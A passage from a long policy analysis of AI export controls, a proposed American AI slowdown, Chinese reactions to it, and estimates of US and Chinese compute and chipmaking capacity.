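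Huang gave no exact figures, and in the same interview he said that the United States had 100 times more compute than anywhere else. This is consistent with his claim about China, which was that it has enough compute to build a dangerous model, whoever is ahead. That may be true, and it would matter a great deal for security, but it does not show that China would overtake a slower America. That depends on how much compute each country can add each year.

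His point about energy also supports the case for export controls. Cheap power lets China make good use of inefficient chips, but it cannot replace chips that China does not have. Patel pointed out that if China has power to spare, every extra chip it gets adds to its compute. On that reasoning, China's abundant energy makes selling it chips riskier.

A third line of argument is that China can make up for missing chips with talent, better methods and copying. Huang said that China has half the world's AI researchers and that most advances in AI have come from better algorithms. He said hardware improves by about 25% a year, while good computer science can improve performance tenfold. Chip controls do not cover ideas, so China could still use all three even if the controls were perfectly enforced.

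But these substitutes are better at keeping China close than at putting it ahead. American companies can use published methods too, and they have more chips to run them on. Extra researchers add little without chips for their experiments, as the AI Futures Project argued. A company that relies on distillation needs someone else to build the stronger model first.

The last argument is that the lead is only a few months, so any slowdown long enough to help safety would also lose the lead. Suppose the lead is six months and American companies halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs. China gains half a month every month and catches up after a year. American developers make six months' progress in that year, so they gain six extra months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same six months, so under these assumptions the extra time can never exceed the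 lead.

Perfect enforcement would not refute this argument soon, because a lead takes time to grow. But the argument depends on China keeping its pace, which under perfect enforcement it would have to do with its own chips or substitutes for them. A short lead does not by itself show that China can close it.

Each argument has consequences that outsiders could look for:

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
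|---|---|---|
| The controls leak | China has more American chips than legal sales explain, and its developers slow down when a route closes | Routes close and Chinese progress does not change |
| China will make enough chips | Leading Chinese models train entirely on Chinese chips, and buyers stop paying extra for American ones | Chinese developers delay models for lack of chips |
| Talent, methods and copying make up for chips | Chinese models stay equally close while the compute gap widens | The lead grows along with the compute gap |
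| The lead is too short | China soon matches new American models, and gains ground when American companies delay | The lead survives a long American delay |

The November rule offers an early test, because data centres abroad have to comply by 17 February 2027. If Chinese developers depend heavily on rented chips and BIS enforces the rule, their progress should slow over the following months. If their progress doesn't slow, they may have found another way around the controls, obtained enough Chinese chips or learned to manage with fewer chips. Researchers would need to count chips to tell which.

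If Chinese developers rely mainly on copying, they should take longer to match models that American companies hold back than models that anyone can use, because they could not freely train on the outputs of a model that is held back. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview in April but kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities.

### Tighter controls or freer sales

Huang wants the United States to stay ahead, but he also wants to sell China more chips. He argues that if China will have enough chips anyway, the controls only make America lose the Chinese market and push Chinese developers onto Huawei's hardware. He told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei chips first, because models designed for Huawei's chips would run worse on American ones. Developers around the world might then choose Huawei too.

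Patel doubted that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on them. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products there, and Chinese companies still built strong rivals. American laboratories already run their models on chips from several makers. Huang answered that chips are harder to replace than cars because developers build so much software around them. Even if he is right, selling chips to China is safe only if China has enough of its own. If it doesn't, each chip it buys helps it catch up during the years when an American slowdown would be most vulnerable.

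Leaks in the export controls are a reason to enforce them better. If Chinese developers depend on American chips, better enforcement would hurt them. A short American lead is also a reason to tighten the controls, since the United States can't spare much of it. The Trump administration has tightened some controls and loosened others, restricting overseas chip rentals while licensing exports of the H200.

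Huang and many supporters of the controls also disagree about diplomacy. He calls China an adversary but thinks that turning it into an enemy makes the world less safe. He wants American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other and agree on what nobody should use AI for.

### Whether a slower America would slow China too

Amodei accepts much of the argument from a short lead. In his plan, as Parekh puts it, "the pause stops where the lead stops". But he disagrees with his critics about how long the lead is and how much export controls can extend it.

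Supporters of pacing also reply that a slower America would leave Chinese developers less to learn from, an argument the newsletter essay *America First* made about releases. In the earlier example, if half of Chinese progress came from following American work, halving the American pace would cut China's pace by a quarter. A six-month lead would then last two years instead of one and give American developers a year of extra time. If three-quarters of Chinese progress came that way, they would gain two years.

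Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American work, and the share could change. China could keep advancing for a while by using what American companies have already published, but a Chinese company that caught up would have to make further advances on its own. The argument that an American slowdown would also slow China is weakest against the claim that China will make its own chips, because with enough compute and its own methods, China would not have to wait for American advances.

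It is also in tension with the crackdown on distillation that Amodei wants, because an American slowdown would hold China back less if China could copy less from American models.

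## The view that controls cancel an American offer of restraint

Amodei's plan treats China as a rival that America must keep behind for the next few years and then, in the last step, as a partner in a global agreement. Critics in China and the West think treating China as a rival will ruin the chance of an agreement, because Beijing has no reason to see an American slowdown as restraint while Washington is also trying to slow China down.

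### The official reply

The Chinese government said little about the essay. On 14 September 2026, two days after it appeared, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a regular briefing that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. Guo also called on all parties to promote open and inclusive AI development. In the remarks quoted by Xinhua, the state news agency, in *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo neither rejected a slowdown nor mentioned chips.

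On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Chinese commerce ministry's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) shows that it answered a question about the accusation the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the spokesperson took the accusation as further proof that America was pursuing technological hegemony and a "computing power monopoly". Amodei's essay came out three days after the ministry's answer, so Stan was wrong to report that the ministry had called the essay proof of American hegemonic aims.

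The statement is still useful evidence of how Beijing viewed American AI policy, but it cannot count as a Chinese refusal of a slowdown because it came before anyone had offered one. Amodei then asked for a crackdown on the practice the ministry had just defended.

According to Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, Beijing finds it ironic that Washington asks for cooperation while restricting the compute that cooperation would require (reported in The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

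### State media and Chinese analysts

Chinese state media were much harsher than Guo. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true agenda was to curb China's AI development and shut China out of global AI governance. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) also quotes a warning that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Beijing Daily had published a commentary with a similar "Cold War" headline the day after the essay. Beijing is content for people to read such pieces, but they don't establish its negotiating position.

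Hu Xijin (2026), a prominent commentator and former editor-in-chief of the Global Times, makes a more careful case in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (roughly, "Amodei wants to make the AI slowdown a cage for China's AI"). Hu grants that Amodei really wants to reduce the risks, but objects that Amodei also wants the slowdown to hold China back, and says so openly by asking for bans on chips and chipmaking equipment. Hu thinks AI is still embedded in geopolitics, not the other way round, and that Chinese readers who share Amodei's fears should therefore ask how Washington might use a slowdown against China.

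Hu is less convincing on how much the controls hurt. Hu's first article, a day earlier, said Chinese companies had matched American models despite the chip blockade by using fewer chips and cleverer designs. If that is right, the controls don't constrain China very much. They can still be a serious obstacle to an agreement even if they fail, because Beijing may resent the attempt. But if China has largely got round them, it would lose less by agreeing to slow down.

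Three researchers gave the Global Times their views the day after the essay, and only one argued that controls and cooperation conflict. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's case contradictory. He said Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide would eventually require Chinese cooperation, yet wants to restrict chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead.

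The other two talked mainly about money. Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thinks Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei, said technology companies gain from making AI look dangerous. Liu argued that once people see AI as decisive for national security, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", and its valuation rises. Liu added that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

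Xiao and Liu hold academic posts, but a state newspaper chose which of their remarks to print. Suspicion of Amodei's motives evidently extends beyond state media, however. Scholars at Fudan University had reached a similar conclusion when they analyzed an earlier policy essay of his and found that its proposals overlapped closely with Anthropic's commercial interests.

Two days after Guo's briefing, the Global Times extended the charge to Amodei's American opponents. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes analysts who think companies asking for a slowdown and politicians refusing one both want to contain China. One of them, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, expected no company to slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, who works at a commerce ministry research institute, said Americans assume other countries would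 do to the US what it would do to them.

Irene Zhang, who writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks this suspicion overlooks how sincerely people like Amodei believe that democracies must lead in AI. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes political analysts in Beijing who study American balance sheets and opinion polls for signs of a coordinated plot against China. Zhang considers their methods reasonable but thinks they tend to miss this sincerity. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang explained the belief to a Chinese attendee with long experience around AI, who found it almost too simple to be true.

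Knowing Amodei's beliefs better might not help much. In a blog post that spread widely in China, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared the prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but found the reaction on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive. Liu objects to American control of the best AI, so learning that Amodei sincerely wants that control would not reassure him.

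This hostility predates the slowdown proposal. After Amodei defended export controls in early 2025, a member of a WeChat group for Chinese AI professionals replied that "blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter". Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, which collected the reactions, also reported that many in such groups thought Amodei was not entirely wrong.

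### Why a rival might see no concession

Xiang's argument does not depend on Amodei being greedy or dishonest. Suppose America leads China by six months, the controls halve China's pace, and American companies then halve their own. A year later, American companies have given up half a year of progress, but their lead is still six months. A Chinese official looking at the gap would see no concession to reciprocate.

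Amodei's conditions encourage this reading. Guancha, a Chinese news site, stressed his condition that the slowdown must protect the lead of America and its allies. If the measures against China slow its progress more than America slows its own, that lead will grow during a period of supposed American restraint.

Export controls are also much easier to see than a slowdown. BIS publishes its rules, and Chinese buyers notice them at once. A slowdown takes place inside private laboratories, where outsiders can hardly tell a deliberate delay from a technical problem. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) exploited this uncertainty by pointing out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's later training delay is a small exception to Ma's prediction.

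Outside evaluators could make a slowdown more visible, and China had already asked for something similar. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 30 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV set out terms for AI talks, under which America would first have to prove that its own AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Amodei's embedded evaluators partly meet that condition, but Beijing might not trust evaluators whom American companies had let in on their own terms.

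### Western critics and the danger of a long lead

Several Western critics expect the controls not only to remove China's reason to slow down but also to make the race faster and more dangerous. The 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to the idea in AI safety research that governments could limit misuse by limiting access to chips, because advanced AI needs so many of them. In the essay's account, American policymakers then turned a general safeguard into a measure aimed at China. Without China's government and companies, nobody can set safety rules that the whole world accepts.

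The essay also quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between America and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Its most serious claim is that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the advanced chips, if it believed that American companies were close to AI that would give them a decisive advantage.

Bauschard applies the same fear to Amodei's plan. Amodei treats a large lead as a cushion that allows time for safety, but China could see it as "a closing window", a last chance to act before the advantage becomes permanent. The lead could then provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent.

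Both critics are predicting how Chinese leaders would behave in a crisis, and neither offers direct evidence of what those leaders intend. A slowdown would delay the point at which American AI becomes overwhelming, which should make Beijing less desperate, but tighter controls would make it harder for China to be ready by then. The Cairo Review essay appeared before Amodei proposed slowing down, and its argument fits a full-speed American race better than a slower one.

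ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions Anthropic's urgency. It notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's later scenarios moved the date to 2028. Poor relations with China might be worth accepting for a lead if two years decide the outcome, but not if the competition goes on for decades.

Amodei's language may do damage of its own, and he could drop it without giving up any of the controls. Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, calls it unrealistic to expect China at the negotiating table after Amodei's talk of a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary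 made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but admits that the study did not cover political leaders.

Anthropic had argued the opposite in May, saying that a lead of 12 to 24 months would strengthen its efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A country far behind may have more to gain from a deal. But Anthropic also wrote about a chance to "lock in" that lead, and a rival has little reason to negotiate if the result is already fixed.

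### Restraint and denial as separate acts

The claim that controls cancel restraint is too strong. A country can slow its own AI development while refusing to sell chips to others, and the slowdown is still real. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while Western countries kept up an embargo on advanced technology for the Soviet bloc.

The Cold War comparison has a weakness, however. The Soviet Union could build missiles without the embargoed goods, and by 1972 it had roughly as many as America. But chip controls restrict the main input to the technology a slowdown is meant to limit, and they apply to the country that is already behind.

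American companies would also lose customers and investors in a slowdown. This is a fair answer to Ma and others who call the proposal a trick, since a company that loses money by waiting has done more than talk. It is a weaker answer to Xiang, because China does not benefit when Anthropic's shareholders lose money.

China's gain depends on how strong the controls are and how China responds. In the following example, America starts six months ahead and halves its pace for a year. The controls, where they apply, cut China's pace by a quarter. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

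| | American lead after a year if China does not slow down | American lead after a year if China also halves its pace |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0 months | 6 months |
| Controls | 3 months | 7.5 months |

The left-hand column is evidence against the critics' view. Even with the controls in force, China closes half the gap, so America has given up something that Beijing can see. If America had not slowed down, its lead would have grown to nine months. The visible concession disappears only if the controls slow China at least as much as America slows itself, and even then America has forgone a larger lead.

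The right-hand column supports this view. A matching Chinese slowdown would keep the gap where it was if there were no controls, but with controls China would be choosing to end the year further behind than it began. An American who describes this as both sides halving their pace is asking China to accept two constraints, the controls and its own slowdown.

The problem would also outlast the slowdown. American companies could keep building data centres while they slowed work on models, and so come out with many more chips than they had at the start. If the agreement then broke down, they could speed up at once, while China would still be short of chips. Beijing would have to weigh that risk when judging the offer.

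The argument therefore holds only for a reciprocal slowdown. America can slow down for its own safety whatever it does about chips, though China would gain some ground. But it cannot expect China to match the slowdown as a fair trade while the controls mean that China, as the weaker side, would give up more by doing so. To make the trade fair, Washington would have to offer something on the controls themselves, such as a promise to ease them as China complied.

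This argument assumes that Beijing cares only about its position relative to America. If AI could escape human control, an accident in an American laboratory would endanger China too, and an American slowdown would make China safer whatever the size of the gap. Chinese analysts cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) make this point, warning that no winner of the race could escape the risks. If they are right, China has its own reason to want an American slowdown, and perhaps to be careful with its most dangerous models, even with the controls in place.

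The conflict is also smaller for narrow agreements than for a shared limit on the speed of AI development. According to Shultz, Amodei told CBS that America and China could probably agree to ban using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban would hardly change who leads in AI, so China could accept it without falling further behind, whatever chips it is allowed to buy.

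## How much computing power each country has

Figures for the compute gap vary widely in this debate. Scott Alexander says the United States has about ten times China's compute, the AI Futures Project says five times, and Jensen Huang spoke of 100 times more than anywhere else. The newest estimates fit either of the first two figures, depending on what counts as Chinese compute, but none is close to Huang's.

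### What the 2025 figures count

The most quoted figures, from spring 2025, cover a dataset of about 500 large AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China had 15%. The AI Futures Project reached the same split for all advanced AI chips in 2024, with 10% for everyone else. Its figure of a fivefold gap between the United States and China comes from that split.

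The supercomputer shares are based on where the chips are located. A cluster in Texas counts as American no matter who uses it, and chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia do not count towards China's share. The shares exclude chips in smaller data centres.

The dataset also misses most large clusters, covering only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance according to *US vs China*, a website that charts the data. Chinese clusters are probably more likely to be missing than American ones, which would exaggerate the American lead. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. If the dataset caught 15% of American performance but only 10% of Chinese performance, the true ratio would be 3.3 to one instead of five to one.

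### Counting by location and by owner in 2026

*Geopolitics of AI*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, uses customs records to estimate where AI compute is located. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so trade data show where most of them go next. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), from the Taiwanese site yam News, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its share of compute is lower because it depends more on weaker chips.

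Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Estimates therefore put China's share at 15%, 10% or 5%. A more detailed count shows that most of the difference between the two 2026 figures comes from differing definitions.

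### How researchers build a national estimate

A researcher starts with the number of each type of chip shipped to a country and multiplies it by that chip's performance. The next steps are to subtract chips that have failed or gone out of use, and to add smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* goes through almost all of these steps for China. Chinese customers bought about 1,495,000 H20s, for example. Each has about 0.15 of an H100's processing power, so together they come to about 224,000 H100-equivalents. The same sum for every other chip gives these totals:

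| Source of the compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for legal purchases is narrow because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. The figures for smuggled and rented computing power come mostly from simulations based on scattered reports. The low and high ends of the total are roughly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. This assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction, so the range for the total is probably too wide.

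ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have stopped working, but the oldest Nvidia chips in its count, the A100 and A800, make up only about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them had failed, the total would fall by less than 4%.

In one of two rough checks on the result, Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China would need for the models it trains and serves, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Corvino calls this method the less precise of the two and admits to a lot of guessing, so the close match is partly luck.

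The other check is China's official figures. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision by June 2025. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second and an H100 performs about 10^15, so this equals roughly 790,000 H100s. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to an official speech that gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s if the precision is the same. Capacity probably did not double in six months, so the two totals may cover different things. The later one is fairly close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China.

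ChinaTalk's breakdown also explains most of the disagreement between the published shares. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Counting only legal purchases and Huawei's chips, China has about 6% of that, close to Epoch AI's figure for ownership. Counting all the chips inside China, the share is 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure from customs records, although that figure includes part of 2026. Adding rented chips brings the share to 14%.

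The United States has about seven times as much compute as China by location. By ownership the ratio is closer to 14 to one, since the five largest American cloud companies alone own about 70% of the world's compute. If we count all the compute that Chinese companies can use, the ratio falls to about five to one. This last ratio is the most relevant to a slowdown, because Chinese companies can train models on rented chips too. It is also the least certain, and BIS's November rule on overseas data centres should raise it.

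All these figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a country's share of this year's chips soon matters more than its share of older chips. The American share of new computing power has been rising.

### From Nvidia B200s to Huawei Ascends

National shares do not show what it takes to build one large cluster from weaker chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank, gives an example. To match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading chip at the time. The conversion works like this:

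1. A B200 has about 2.3 times the processing power of an H100, so 100,000 of them equal 230,000 H100s.
2. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 Ascend 910Cs as about 499,000 H100-equivalents, which makes each one worth 0.77.
3. Dividing 230,000 by 0.77 gives about 299,000 Ascends.

ChinaTalk uses 2.5 for the B200, which raises the result to about 325,000. Both results rely on the peak speeds in the makers' specifications. In practice the Ascend cluster would have further disadvantages.

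Huawei chips would use about twice as much electricity as OpenAI's mix of chips for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each. At those rates, 230,000 H100-equivalents would take about 480 megawatts with Huawei chips and 260 megawatts with OpenAI's mix. The comparison is rough, because the Horinger site includes the older Ascend 910B and OpenAI's chips are of several generations. China has power to spare, as Huang points out, so the extra electricity is mainly an added expense.

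Slow connections between chips are a harder problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that Nvidia's link is more than ten times as fast as the standard connection used with Huawei's 910C. Huawei has since built a faster network for a system of 384 chips, but it still has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

That network uses 6,912 optical modules in each 16-rack system, or 18 per chip, according to *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* by the market research firm Forrester. At that rate, a cluster of 300,000 Ascends would need about 5.4 million modules, not counting those that connect one system to another. Forrester considers the design a strength because every chip can reach every other directly. It may well be, but operators have to keep all those modules working.

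A cluster with three times as many equally reliable chips also has three times as many failures, each of which can interrupt a training run. If the average chip failed once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one about every 26 minutes and a cluster of 300,000 about every nine minutes.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. But the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic AI chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese hardware can handle large training runs, though 50,000 chips is only a sixth of the number in RAND's example.

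Nobody has published a reliable figure for these losses combined. Suppose, for illustration, that Ascends in a large cluster did useful work 30% of the time and B200s 40%. China would then need 400,000 Ascends to match the 100,000 B200s.

### How much of the gap is money

Chinese companies would probably have fewer chips even without the controls, because they spend far less. Chan (2026) testified to a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of more than $160 billion for each American company. In June the Carnegie Endowment (2026) put spending by the largest American technology companies at some $670 billion for the year, about 2% of American GDP.

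Chan says that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of capital as well as chips. Liang Wenfeng has said that money was never DeepSeek's problem, but DeepSeek may be an exception. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that the controls made each unit of compute about 60% more expensive for them. If American companies pay the price that Chinese ones would pay without controls, the gap should be 6.4 to one (4 × 1.6), which is close to the ratio by location. On these figures, lower spending accounts for more of the gap than higher prices do.

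The effects of spending and of the export controls can't be fully separated, because the controls hold down spending as well as raising prices. A company can't spend money on chips that nobody may sell it. But the figures suggest that China would not catch up at once if Washington lifted the controls, and that the gap is partly a Chinese choice. Beijing could decide to pay for many more chips during an American slowdown. The controls would then matter more than they do now, because they would limit what the extra money could buy.

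### One large project or a national total

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a CSIS paper by Barath Harithas, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. Harithas argued that these totals would not decide the outcome, because China needs only enough compute in one place for one laboratory to match its best American rivals. The largest American cluster at the time had about 100,000 chips, and Harithas thought China could match that and possibly keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

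This would get harder as training runs grew. Harithas expected that a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030. Smuggled chips, weakened Nvidia chips and Chinese chips together would then no longer be enough.

American data centres have since become much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has the capacity of nearly 1.2 million H100s. To match it, Huawei would need about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, more than twice as many as ChinaTalk says China has acquired.

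But a developer does not need the world's largest data centre to train a strong model. If the Ascends at Horinger did useful work 40% of the time, the site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. At 20%, it would take ten weeks. A run ten times as large would take almost a year even at the higher rate. So Harithas's argument holds up well for modest runs, but scaling up would still be difficult.

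China could also pool its chips in a national project. The AI Futures Project assumed that two-thirds of China's compute would go into one from 2026. Two-thirds of the chips that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, but it used only about half of them for research and training and the rest to serve users. A Chinese national project could therefore have had more compute for research and training than OpenAI did, despite the seven-to-one gap between the two countries.

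This is the best evidence for Harithas's view, but such a project would be hard to carry out. The chips come in more than a dozen types, belong to many companies and are spread across many places. Pooling them would leave everyone else in China with a third of the country's compute. OpenAI's supply had also quadrupled in a year, so the project would have had to keep growing to match it.

RAND's commentary accepts that China can train competitive models but argues that a country's total compute still matters. It compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still build one excellent product, but it cannot make many units or try out many new products. RAND also describes AI systems as virtual employees. A country with ten times the compute can put about ten times as many of them to work, including on AI research.

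In the Center for a New American Security paper *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) adds that the advantage compounds, because experiments lead to better methods, which make all the other compute more productive. On this view, a rival that can match one training run still falls behind over time.

Much of the compute in national totals has nothing to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's supply. A country's total is a good guide to how widely it can use AI, but the compute available to its best laboratory is a better guide to who will build the next frontier model.

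### What happens if American training runs stop growing

If the United States capped the size of training runs, China would have a fixed target, and the point at which Harithas expects its improvised supply to fail might never come. Egan cites research showing that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months. If that continued, China would need only a quarter as much compute after 16 months to match the same American model. Meanwhile, Epoch AI projects that the Horinger site will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

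Under a cap, American companies could keep buying chips and use the spare compute to serve customers, test models for safety or run more small experiments. The American lead in total compute might therefore keep growing while China caught up on the largest training run.

How much that larger total protected the American lead would depend on what the slowdown allowed. If developers could run unlimited experiments, they would keep finding better methods, and AI systems could do a growing share of the work. America would probably stay ahead, but AI progress would not slow much. If the slowdown also limited compute for research, the extra chips would bring in revenue and allow a quick restart, but they would do little to keep American models ahead in the meantime.

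Amodei's pacing falls between these cases, because companies would keep training larger models but take longer over each one. Chinese developers would still need more chips to match each new model, but they would have more time to gather them.

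## What China can manufacture for itself

Extra time to gather chips helps China only if somebody can supply them. Washington can refuse export licences and cut off chip rentals, but it has less control over chips that China makes at home. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of the processors for these chips. Memory makers, chiefly ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), are trying to supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging firms join the processors and memory, and Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips, writes the software and builds the finished systems. Memory has usually been the scarcest of these inputs for Huawei.

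### Printing fine circuits with older machines

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, belongs to the 7-nanometre class, a name that now indicates only how tightly a factory packs transistors, not the size of any part of the chip. In a 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches about 224 million.

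SMIC gets this density by using DUV machines to expose the same layer of the chip several times. For each exposure, it applies a light-sensitive coating to the wafer, prints one part of the pattern and etches that part. In another method, it deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, which leaves two narrow lines in place of one.

If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, a machine can process only a quarter as many wafers for that layer in the same time. Each exposure also ruins some chips. If the loss were 1% per exposure, an illustrative figure, 90% of chips would work after ten exposures and 67% after forty. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese research firm, relayed a press report that repeated exposure probably lowers SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, and makes it hard to match American chips on cost. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes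 about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware, while TSMC takes about three for similar processes.

SMIC is still improving. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process. Its circuits were denser than before, but it was much less efficient than foreign rivals.

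A poor manufacturing process affects large chips most, because one defect can ruin a whole die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is about e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

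This helps explain why Huawei's newer AI chip is weaker than the one before it. The Ascend 910C joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. The Ascend 950, which Huawei introduced in 2026, depends much more on SMIC and joins two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard wafer would yield enough working dies for nine 910Cs or 31 of the newer chips. Each 950 has about 50% of an H100's processing power, compared with 77% for the 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides about twice as much in total as a wafer of 910Cs.

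Analysts disagree about whether SMIC can make enough advanced chips. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. It expected chip fabrication to stop limiting production of Huawei's Ascend chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, think SMIC's capacity is a more immediate constraint than chip design. *华为43%，寒武11%* ("Huawei 43%, Cambricon 11%"), a column on the Chinese business site TMTPost, puts the two companies' combined share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at more than half.

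The two views are compatible because a small designer can run out of processors while Huawei has more than it can pair with memory. Huawei also makes a version of the 950 that appears not to use HBM, and printing capacity matters more for that version.

China's chipmaking capacity will probably keep growing. SemiAnalysis said in 2025 that ASML could still sell China the NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can make 7-nanometre-class chips, even for some SMIC sites. Huawei is equipping its own factories, which Tom's Hardware says could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now. But Chinese production still depends partly on foreign suppliers. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC and CXMT also bought large amounts of chemicals and materials from foreign companies that were their only suppliers.

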